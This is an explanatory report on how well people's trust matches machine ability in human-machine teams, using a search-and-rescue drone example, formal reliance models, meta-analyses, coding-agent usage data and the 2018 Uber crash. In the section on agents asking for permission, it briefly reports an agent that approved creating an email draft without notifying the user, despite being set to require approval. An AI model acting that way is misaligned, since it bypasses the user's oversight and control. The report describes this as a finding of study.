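# Trust calibration in human-machine teams compared with standard autonomous systems

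## What a human-machine team is, and what it means to trust one's partner well

A human-machine team is a person and a machine that share a higher goal, affect each other's situation and adjust their decisions to each other. For example, a searcher on foot and a drone system might be looking for two hikers missing on a hillside. The drone system chooses on its own which sector to search first, and chooses again when the searcher changes course or a battery runs low. The searcher decides where to walk based partly on the drone system's reports and how far to trust them. A searcher who trusts the reports skips the sectors already covered, while one who doesn't will search them again, and the drone system, which takes the searcher's position into account, will then fly somewhere else.

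Trust calibration is the fit between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) traces the idea to ergonomics research of the 1980s. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the problem then as helping operators of automated equipment decide when to rely on their tools. Unlike a controller in a paper mill, the drone system picks new goals according to where the searcher is standing, so the searcher's trust influences where the drone flies.

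Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, argued that this makes trust a bigger problem in a team than with a standard autonomous system, which makes its own decisions in carrying out assigned tasks but does not coordinate with a person towards a shared higher goal. They wrote at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, for people who test military systems before the forces use them. When the machine is a teammate, they argued, testers have especially strong reason to check whether trust is calibrated. Trust also makes the machine's own decisions harder to evaluate, above all its choices of goal, because trust shapes the person's decisions, which in turn shape the machine's. Porter and colleagues call this a feedback loop, but they don't state the link needed to complete it, from the team's results back to the person's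 trust. The whole argument takes up one paragraph of a long document and cites no experiment.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) had raised this worry at the institute two years earlier. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, they warned that an autonomous machine can meet too many combinations of inputs, memory contents and possible actions for anyone to test even a representative sample. The number grows even faster, they added, when the machine shares perceiving, reasoning or choosing with a person. They wanted designers to decide in advance what type and level of operator trust would make the pair most effective. The institute's work treated trust mainly as something to design for in 2018, and by 2020 also as an obstacle to measurement.

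The US Department of Defense has since adopted the vocabulary. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires test strategies for AI-enabled and autonomous systems to include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming, although the manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning or generative AI. Its guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists calibrated trust among the areas where testing during development can prevent costly rework. However, the department acknowledges in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) that its models and measures for human-machine teams are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

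### Three kinds of decision

Porter and colleagues sorted machines by the decisions the machines make, where a decision is a selection among alternatives and implies no awareness. They had a practical reason to avoid arguing about which machines are truly autonomous or intelligent. When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programs to identify themselves if they involved AI, none replied, although the center itself had counted several hundred.

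An *executive decision* is a choice of goal, sub-goal or constraint. The drone system makes one when it decides to search the gully before the ridge, and another when it rules out flying near the rescue helicopter. A *perceptual decision* is a judgement about the current situation, for example that the warm patch under the trees is a person and not a sheep. A *procedural decision* is a choice of the next action towards a goal already set, such as dropping to thirty metres and circling the patch. Porter and colleagues describe these as decisions about "should", about "is", and about "how" or "what next".

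The scheme is based on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 account of problem solving, which describes a problem as a space of possible states, together with procedures that lead from one state to another. The solver starts in an initial state and looks for a path to a goal state. For the drone system, a state might record which sectors it has covered, how much battery remains and where the searcher is. Flying to the next sector is a procedure, and the goal state is one in which the team has found the hikers. To move through the space, the solver needs a goal, a representation of the present state and a way of picking the next procedure, and each need corresponds to one kind of decision. The representation always leaves things out, and if the drone system's representation omits the searcher, the system cannot adjust to the searcher.

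Porter and colleagues warn against ranking the three kinds of decision with executive decisions at the top as the most advanced and most dangerous. A pressure-triggered landmine makes a perceptual decision and is about as simple as a machine can be. Mistaking a person for a target, or a hiker for a sheep, can do as much harm as choosing a bad goal. A machine can also complete a complicated task without setting any sub-goals if its developers train it on a single signal, such as winning the game, and it explores enough of the possibilities. For a tester, executive decisions differ in being hard to judge, because a long and indirect series of steps separates choosing a sector from finding a hiker.

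The kinds also apply task by task. The drone system may be free to choose its sectors and classify what its camera detects, while the searcher decides whether to call in the helicopter. Porter and colleagues recommend asking which decisions a machine makes in each task instead of calling it "partially autonomous".

### Teammate or tool

Porter and colleagues define a machine as a person's teammate when the two can influence each other's situation, work towards a common higher-level goal, and coordinate their actions or decisions. All three conditions must hold. Two agents that get in each other's way without sharing a goal are not a team, although a tester still has to watch for accidents caused by their interaction. Two units fighting far apart in the same war may share the goal of winning it but never affect each other's situation, so they are not a team either.

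The drone system in the example meets all three conditions. Its reports change what the searcher knows and where they go, and the searcher's movements change which ground still needs covering. Both are working to find the hikers. The system takes into account what the searcher is doing when it picks its sectors.

In a different design, the searcher draws a box on a tablet, and the drone flies a pattern over it, marks warm spots, and then hovers until someone draws another box. This drone is still a tool, even if it flies superbly and every turn is its own procedural decision. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) lists the marks of a tool: it handles inputs rather than goals, needs direct instruction before it acts, and completes only the functions someone has assigned to it. In one of the paper's examples, a search-and-rescue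 mission, a person and a machine that each take a separate section of the zone do not count as a team, even though both are searching for the same people.

Porter and colleagues give the example of an uncrewed aircraft built as a wingman for a human pilot. It holds formation, engages the targets the pilot specifies and warns of threats. A human wingman does the same things, but does them for the sake of the mission and would stop if the mission required it. The aircraft does not act with reference to the mission, and Porter and colleagues compare it to a glider on a very flexible tether. This suggests a practical check for the shared goal, which is otherwise the vaguest of the three conditions. The check is whether the machine drops its assigned task when the mission requires it. If a radio call reports the hikers on the far side of the valley, a teammate would abandon its sector instead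 of finishing its search pattern as a tool would.

To coordinate with a partner, a machine only needs to represent the partner's actions as part of the situation and choose its own actions accordingly. The two need no joint plan, and the machine does not have to be aware that it has a partner. OpenAI Five, a group of programs that played the video game Dota 2, learned to coordinate this way although nobody had explicitly trained it to do so.

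Teaming also doesn't depend on how closely a person supervises the machine. The Department of Defense's manual defines an autonomous system by its authority to make decisions without human intervention, and both drones could meet that definition. A drone system could be a teammate even if it asked for approval before each new sector, or a tool even if nobody supervised it. In 2020 Porter and colleagues thought that most systems said to involve teaming were really tools. That judgment needs to be revisited now that AI agents routinely set their own sub-goals.

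People do adjust to tools. Porter and colleagues remark that someone given a hammer with an odd handle will swing it differently. A searcher's trust in the box-flying drone also affects the search, because it governs which boxes the searcher draws and whether they check the drone's work. But this drone chooses the same way whoever draws the boxes, so a tester can study how it chooses separately from the searcher. The teammate, however, chooses sectors partly in response to the searcher.

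### Trust, reliance and calibration

In this report, trust means a person's belief that they can depend on the machine when failure would matter. The standard definition comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In this account, beliefs give rise to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour, so trust is one step beyond belief. The difference between belief and attitude is small for most of this report's purposes, but both differ greatly from behaviour.

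*Reliance* is the behaviour of using the machine, following its advice or leaving work to it. Some researchers have defined trust itself as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the state of having put oneself at risk. Lee and See resist this because other things besides trust affect what people do, so trust can't be inferred from behaviour alone. A searcher may trust the drone completely but ignore its report because they have no free hand to open the tablet. Another may have little faith in the report but follow it because they are too tired to climb the ridge and look.

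*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches what the machine can do. A person over-trusts a machine when their trust exceeds its ability and under-trusts it when their trust falls short, which Lee and See call "distrust." In their example of over-trust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of under-trust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits the controllers could have brought. Researchers call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse.

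Lee and See draw the relation as a graph, which is easiest to picture with reliability on both axes. The horizontal axis shows the machine's actual reliability, from never succeeding to always succeeding, and the vertical axis shows its reliability as the person perceives it. The two are equal along the diagonal, where the person's trust is calibrated. A person above the diagonal over-trusts the machine, expecting more successes than it delivers, and a person below it under-trusts the machine, expecting fewer. A searcher who expects little from a bad drone is therefore as well calibrated as one who expects a lot from a good one.

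*CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for tracking trust calibration while people work, defines calibration numerically. H is an estimate of the person's trust and M is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, both on the same scale, and the gap between them is Δ = H − M. A designer chooses a tolerance τ, smaller where the risks are higher. If Δ is greater than τ, the person over-trusts the machine. If Δ is less than −τ, the person under-trusts it. Anything in between counts as well calibrated.

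The calculation needs a single value for H and a single value for M, but a machine rarely has just one level of ability. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the drone spots 90% of people on open heath and 50% under trees. A searcher who has seen a mixture of both expects it to spot 70% anywhere. Over searches split evenly between heath and woodland, the average gap is zero, so the searcher appears perfectly calibrated. But Δ is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on the heath and 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 under the trees. With a tolerance of 0.1, the searcher is miscalibrated in both places. They will search the heath again on foot for little gain and skip the woodland, where the hikers may be lying.

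This is why "do you trust it?" has no single answer. Porter and colleagues note that people commonly reply "It depends". They consider this reply correct and say testers should measure trust for each task and condition rather than for the system as a whole. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that explain their outputs. It treats calibration as a question of whether trust and reliance match what the system can do in the conditions its users meet, which a high or low overall score does not show.

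Lee and See name three respects in which trust can be too coarse. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of ability. The searcher who expects seven in ten everywhere shows no resolution, because their trust stays the same even when the drone's performance differs greatly. *Functional specificity* is how far trust attaches to particular functions. One might reasonably trust the drone system to recognise body heat, a perceptual decision, but doubt its choice of sectors, an executive decision. *Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows changes over time. Trust with high temporal specificity falls when fog comes in and recovers when the fog lifts.

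Porter and colleagues include the consequences of failure among the things trust depends on. This doesn't quite fit a definition of trust in terms of ability, because the drone is just as good at spotting people when the missing hiker is a child. The higher stakes do change how much reliability the searcher should demand before leaving a sector to the drone. Two searchers with the same well-calibrated trust can therefore both be right to rely on the drone to different degrees.

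Trust can also match ability by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* reports a stricter standard from the automation literature, under which trust is appropriate only when the machine's trustworthiness *causes* it. A searcher who expects nine successes in ten because the drone looks expensive may be exactly right on a clear day over open heath. If the drone succeeds less often in fog, the searcher will still expect nine in ten, because its appearance hasn't changed.

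## How trust changes what people decide

A searcher's trust affects the search only through what the searcher does. It can change at least five decisions, including whether to use the drone system at all and whether to accept its reports. Accepting them means going to look when the system reports a warm patch and staying away when it reports a sector clear. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people were more cautious with automation that signals a problem than with automation that signals all is well. In a search, it would be better to be more cautious about all-clear reports, since a false one does more harm than an unnecessary walk.

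The searcher also decides how closely to check the drone system's work, for example by replaying the footage or walking the sector again. They decide which work to leave to the system, perhaps the heath but not the woods, and what information to give it. A searcher who expects the system to make good use of a boot print will stop to enter the location, while one who doesn't will keep walking, so the system will choose its next sector without that information.

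These decisions can change independently. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Some participants saw no sign of the model's uncertainty, while others saw it marked for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. Marking words made people agree with the model more often. Marking steps did not, but it led people to check the web less, which measuring agreement alone would not have shown.

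### Trust against self-confidence

In the simplest formal account, a person relies on a machine when their trust that it will manage a task (T) exceeds their confidence that they can manage it themselves (S), with both measured on the same scale. If T is not greater than S, they work by hand. People also differ in how much they lean towards or against automation in general, and adding a term b for that leaning changes the rule from T > S to T − S > b.

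John Lee and Neville Moray developed this idea in the early 1990s with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run the plant by hand or assign parts of it to three automatic controllers. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) describes four experiments in which operators rated their trust and self-confidence as they worked. A statistical model that followed the two ratings over time and allowed for each operator's bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the controllers. The model held up in a repeat experiment with different faults. This is strong evidence that trust and self-confidence together track use, but weaker evidence about trust alone, because self-confidence and the individual biases also contribute to the variance explained.

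People can misjudge their own ability independently of how much they trust a machine. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. They also describe a study of a car navigation aid, in which the aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and use more in a familiar city, where drivers were more confident in themselves.

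The threshold rule also shows when miscalibrated trust does harm. The drone spots 90% of people on open heath and 50% under trees, but the searcher expects it to spot 70% everywhere. Suppose the searcher finds 80% of people on the heath on foot and 60% in the woods, and knows it. The searcher then makes the wrong choice in both places. On the heath, self-confidence of 0.8 exceeds trust of 0.7, so the searcher walks and finds 80% of people where the drone would have found 90%. In the woods, trust of 0.7 exceeds self-confidence of 0.6, so the searcher relies on the drone, which finds 50% where the searcher would have found 60%.

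If the searcher were worse at the job, finding 60% on the heath and 40% in the woods, their trust would be as badly calibrated as before, but it would exceed their self-confidence in both places. They would leave both to the drone, and both choices would be right. Under this rule, miscalibrated trust leads to a wrong decision about use only when it changes whether trust exceeds self-confidence. A searcher with perfectly calibrated trust can still choose badly if they misjudge their own eyesight.

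One result from the medical questions doesn't fit the threshold rule well. Marking uncertainty, whether for the whole answer or for each step, lowered people's confidence in their own answers but didn't make them agree with the model more often. If their trust in the model had stayed the same, their lower self-confidence should have led some of them to switch to its answer. Perhaps the markings lowered trust as well. The rule also doesn't account for people who combine the model's advice with their own judgement.

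### Trust as a weight on evidence

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a person who combines the two. The person must pick one of two answers, such as whether the hikers are in the gully or on the ridge. Both the person and the machine hold evidence in the form of a log-likelihood ratio: the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence would be if the hikers were in the gully than if they were on the ridge. A positive number favours the gully and a negative one the ridge. If ℓ_H is the person's evidence and ℓ_A the machine's, the person works out

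ℓ = w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A

and chooses the gully if ℓ is above zero. The weights depend on four things:

- **Capability (τ_H for the person, τ_A for the machine)** is how informative each one's evidence is. Deciding alone, either is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A capability of 0 gives 50%, and a capability of 2 gives 84%.
- **Overlap (λ)** is the share of the machine's pieces of evidence that the person already has.
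- **Correlation awareness (α)** runs from 0 to 1 and is the fraction of the overlap that the person allows for.
- **Trust (β)** multiplies the weight on the machine's evidence. At 1 the person applies no discount, below 1 they under-trust the machine, and above 1 they over-trust it.

The weights are then

w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

w_A = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

A person who ignores the overlap entirely has α = 0, and the rule reduces to ℓ_H + βℓ_A. This error, called correlation neglect, makes people count shared evidence twice. In an invented example, the searcher has found boot prints that favour the gully by 3 to 1 and heard a faint shout that favours the ridge by 4 to 1. Together these favour the ridge by 4 to 3, so the searcher heads for the ridge. The drone system has photographed only the same boot prints, and it reports the gully at 3 to 1. The report adds no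 new evidence, but a searcher who treats it as new multiplies the prints in again, gets 9 to 4 for the gully, and turns round.

A searcher who gave the report less than about a quarter of its full weight would have kept going towards the ridge. Trusting a machine too little can therefore protect a person who counts evidence twice. Kong and colleagues show that a machine makes such a person (α = 0) less accurate than they would be alone when two conditions hold: the overlap λ exceeds 1 − β/2, where β is the person's trust, and the machine's capability is below (β + 2λ − 2)/β times the person's. With 90% overlap, a machine reduces the person's accuracy if it has less than 80% of their capability at full trust, or less than 60% at half trust.

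Low trust is a disadvantage when the machine is much more capable than the person. With 50% overlap and full trust, the machine alone outperforms the pair once it exceeds 1.62 times the person's capability. At half trust, that threshold falls to 1.41 times, because the person wastes more of the machine's evidence. The level of trust that makes the pair most accurate therefore depends on how strong the machine is and how much it repeats what the person knows, and it isn't always β = 1.

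"Trust" means something different here. β is a discount that Kong and colleagues infer from people's answers, without linking it to any belief. In Lee and See's terms, it is closer to reliance than to trust.

To estimate β, Kong and colleagues used data from ChatBench, an online experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants gave an answer and a confidence level, saw a response from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, then answered again. In the 2,199 usable pairs of answers, from 315 people, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI's help. Yet the estimate of β was only 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322).

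A gain of 21 points is possible despite such a low weight because strong evidence moves people a long way even when they give it little weight. At β = 0.285, and with no overlap, an AI that gets a question right 98% of the time moves a person about as far as one that gets it right 75% of the time should. The low weight may not be entirely due to distrust. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts. Participants saw a response but not that record, so some may have discounted the AI because they couldn't tell which questions it answered reliably.

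The data barely tested the part of the model that describes double counting, because the estimated overlap was low. It was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and peaked at about 0.20 in mathematics. With β at 0.285, double counting makes people do worse with AI help than alone only when overlap exceeds 0.86. Kong and colleagues could reject the extreme case in which people ignore overlap completely, but could not estimate how much of it people notice. Double counting may matter a great deal when a searcher and a drone look at the same hillside, but we can't tell from ChatBench whether it does.

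Kong and colleagues simulated calibrated trust to estimate its benefit. Wherever the person and the AI disagreed, they replaced the person's final answer with whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, this rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real participants. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the participants, although the paper's abstract describes this as recovering almost nothing. Kong and colleagues attribute this result to the participants being able to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. With the weaker AI, then, judging each answer improved accuracy more than having the right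 general level of trust.

### Pairs and their better member

A pair that always knew whom to believe would never do worse than its better member, since the weaker one could defer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, checked how often real pairs manage this. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

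Pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better member alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When the person was the better of the two, the pair outperformed both members by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments with the same design in which human-AI pairs outperformed the AI alone on one task but not on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the pair 90%. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. They suggest that the better people are at a task, the better they are at recognising when to trust the machine on it. This would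 explain the results well, but it remains a hypothesis because their meta-analysis compared performance, not trust.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They had AI agents search for, screen and read the studies, and checked samples of the work themselves. Across 420 papers, human-AI pairs again outperformed people alone, this time by 0.53. In the 171 results that included the AI's solo performance, pairs did worse than their better member alone by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so it is unclear whether pairs have got better or worse.

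The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that gave the person and the AI separate sub-tasks in advance, and they showed no significant benefit. By 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues had enough evidence to link some division of labour with better results than people achieved alone, and better than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. They call the finding exploratory because studies that divide the work may differ in other ways too. If the finding holds, a searcher may gain more from choosing well which sectors to hand over to the machine than from second-guessing every report.

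All these experiments lag behind current technology. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed work, and GPT-4o, gpt-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8b all date from 2024. As models improve, the AI will be the better member of more human-AI pairs, and those are the pairs in which people in the earlier experiments lost the most by overruling it.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

Trust sometimes barely changes behaviour, contrary to the assumption in both formal accounts. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, recount a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Lee and See report a similar mismatch, in which people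 said they preferred an automated aid to a human one but were more likely to reject its help.

In Lee's pasteurisation plant, by contrast, operators' trust ratings closely tracked their use of automatic control. But the operators repeatedly rated particular controllers and could choose between automatic and manual control, which made a link easier to find. Lee and See list several other factors that affect reliance.

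Workload can also affect how closely people monitor automation. Lee and See review a series of experiments in which people who had to monitor highly reliable automation while doing other tasks often missed its failures. People whose only task was to monitor caught almost all of them. The result held when researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rarer faults. Lee and See partly attribute the missed failures to over-trust, but they also mention another reading, in which a busy person sensibly looks less often at something that seldom fails. On that reading, two people with identical trust would check at different rates if one had more to do.

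Time pressure can make people rely on a machine more or less. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to set it up, and a searcher who doubts a report may have no time to check it. People also use machines they don't yet trust, accepting worse results for a while to learn how they behave.

Responsibility also affects whether people delegate. In another simulated pasteurisation plant, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan let people hand over control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was really the same controller. Trust was more strongly linked to the decision to delegate when people thought they were dealing with automation. One explanation is that people see themselves as ultimately responsible for what a machine does, but see responsibility as shared with a human colleague. If so, a searcher who will have to answer for a missed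 hiker may check the drone's work more closely than one who won't, even if both trust it equally.

A searcher ordered to walk every sector will walk those the drone has cleared, however much they trust it. In the threshold rule, orders, effort and accountability can all be included in b, the term first used for a personal leaning. An observer who sees a searcher walk a cleared sector then learns only that T − S did not exceed b, and cannot tell from the walk alone whether the searcher had low trust, high self-confidence or strict instructions.

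### Approving and interrupting coding agents

The largest body of data on people working with machines that choose their own steps comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run it and react to the results. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks for the user's approval before each action. Users can switch to approving everything automatically, and they can interrupt at any time.

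Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share passes 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. If automatic approval signals trust and interruption signals distrust, the two measures conflict on whether trust grows with experience.

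Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise. Users who approve each action in advance can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Users who let the agent run have to interrupt to change its course. The reasons for interrupting support this explanation, though Anthropic used its own model to sort them. In 32% of interruptions, the largest group, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to carry on alone, and in 5%, they had changed their minds about what they wanted. Some of these interruptions are complaints, but people also give a partner missing information when they expect the partner to use it.

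The rise in automatic approval is also an imperfect measure of trust. Anthropic suggests that trust accumulates steadily, but its evidence comes from usage logs, not from asking users. The product starts everyone on manual approval, so part of the rise may come from people finding the setting they wanted all along. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which would need more interruptions. People who dislike the agent are less likely to reach their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

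Long tasks reduce approvals because approving each of hundreds of steps is hard work. Among requests that reach Anthropic's models through other companies' software, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. A person may stop approving every step without having gained any trust in the machine.

Products can also take the decision away from the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The researchers saw Anthropic's Claude, when set to require approval, approve the creation of an email draft without notifying the user. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, so a user could not approve or refuse what the agent did there. The number of approvals users give in such products therefore depends partly on what the designers chose to ask them.

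Independent data show more clearly that delegation and checking can vary separately. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share, most of them using Claude Code. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts whether the agent had written all, some or none of the code. If trust increased delegation and reduced checking together, they should have pushed back less when the agent wrote all of it. They interrupted in 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time.

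Developers objected often, but this did not mean they checked the code thoroughly. An automated scanner detected 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote it themselves. Developers also kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly everything, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher share could result from better code or less scrutiny.

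Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined which decisions people hand over in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model attributed each meaningful decision to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. These two categories roughly match Porter and colleagues' executive and procedural decisions. Users kept most of the executive decisions but left a considerable share, about 30%, to the agent.

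In the same study, each prompt set off about 12 actions by the agent when the user seemed expert at the task, compared with five for novices. The gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and similar value. Under the threshold account, experts should hand over less of the work, because they should be more confident in doing it themselves. Experts may trust the agent more. But the study rated people as expert partly by how precisely they directed the agent and what they asked it to verify, and an agent with precise directions can get further before it needs another prompt.

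## Why miscalibrated trust can do more harm in a team

A person's trust in a standard autonomous system mainly determines whether they use it and when they step in. Both decisions matter. Porter and colleagues say that military users leave behind, switch off or ignore many pieces of equipment, even when procedures require their use, but the claim is based on private conversations and Porter and colleagues give no figures.

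In a team, trust also affects how the partners divide the work, what they tell each other and how well the person does their own part. The person has more to misjudge, too. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human‑AI team trust* that many studies of automation examined only whether a machine could do its job, whereas trusting a partner commonly includes believing that it means to act in one's interest. For the drone system, the equivalent question is whether it will choose the sectors that most help the search, which a searcher could misjudge even while knowing exactly how well it spots people.

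Both too much and too little trust can harm communication. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021), a review from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University, reports that people in human teams generally do better when they volunteer information before anyone asks for it. A searcher who thinks the drone system is useless won't bother to report that a footbridge has washed away. Neither will a searcher who thinks the system detects everything, because they assume it has already detected the damage.

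The effect of trust on a person's own effort is less clear. Lyons and colleagues expect trust within a team to reduce social loafing, the tendency to slack off when others share the work, because people return the trust that others place in them. But people who supervise reliable machines tend to pay less attention. Nobody can yet say in general which effect is stronger when the partner is a machine, so the example below leaves out motivation and covers only where the searcher spends their time.

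### Two sectors and one searcher

Suppose that a missing person is equally likely to be in sector A or sector B (all the figures here are invented). The drone searches B. The searcher can search only A, with a 0.8 probability of finding the person if they are there, or split their effort between the two sectors, with a 0.5 probability of finding the person whichever sector they are in. The searcher and the drone detect people independently, so when both search B, one may find the person even if the other doesn't.

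By day, the drone detects a person in B with probability 0.9. If the searcher leaves B to the drone, the chance of success is

½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.85

If the searcher goes over B again, both of them miss a person there with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so they find a person in B with probability 0.95. But the searcher now has only a 0.5 chance in A, and the overall figure is

½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.725

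By night, the drone's detection rate drops to 0.3, and the same calculation favours the second look.

| | Drone's detection rate in B | Searcher leaves B to the drone | Searcher goes over B again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.9 | **0.85** | 0.725 |
| Night | 0.3 | 0.55 | **0.575** |

The daytime loss of 12.5 percentage points in the overall chance of success comes entirely from sector A. Searching B a second time adds 2.5 points, but neglecting A takes away 15. The searcher's doubts about the drone have harmed the part of the search that didn't involve the drone. Someone who assessed only B would see a slight improvement.

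At night, neglecting A still loses 15 points, but the second search of B gains 17.5. If d is the drone's detection rate, leaving B alone beats searching it again by 0.25d − 0.1, which is positive when d is above 0.4. This is another threshold for reliance, but this one depends on what else the searcher could do with the time.

No single level of trust works for both conditions. A searcher who always expects the average rate of 0.6 will always leave B to the drone. Over 1,000 daytime and 1,000 night-time searches, they would find 1,400 people on average, compared with 1,300 for a searcher who never trusts the drone and 1,425 for one who adjusts to the conditions. With these numbers, under-trust does much more harm than over-trust. The searcher's own work limits the harm from over-trust. Even if the drone detected nothing, a searcher who put full effort into A would still find 40% of people,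 compared with 50% from splitting their effort.

The example doesn't show that a team's mistakes are worse than the ones people make with any machine. A searcher who covered both sectors without the drone would find 50% of people. By day, that is a loss of 35 percentage points, nearly three times the loss from re-searching B, and it comes from the basic decision about whether to use the machine. Working in a team makes further mistakes possible, but each may do less harm than refusing to use the machine at all.

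The four figures would also be the same if the drone were not a teammate and flew over B only because someone had drawn a box around it. The harm arises because one person has to divide limited effort between their own work and checking the machine's. People in teams are nearly always in that position, while people who use standard autonomous systems are sometimes in it and sometimes only have to watch the machine.

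### When the person is the only safeguard

The best reason to doubt that calibrated trust matters more in teams is that a person whose only job is to watch a machine may be the only safeguard against a fatal mistake by it.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software's classification of her kept changing between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time it changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly.

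With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second, to guard against false alarms and let the operator take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

The operator was looking down towards her phone, which streamed a video throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's failure to address *automation complacency* as one of the contributing factors. Automation complacency is the drop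 in attention that typically occurs when a machine rarely fails.

Uber had used two operators in each car until about five months before the crash. It restored the second operator when it resumed testing in December 2018, and added a camera system that alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. While the investigation was still open, Sparrow and colleagues had asked whether crashes like this one came from hardware failures, software defects or deliberate design choices. Design choices mattered a great deal in Tempe, because Uber had designed the software to depend on the operator when it could no longer handle the situation, and had removed most of what might have helped if the operator failed.

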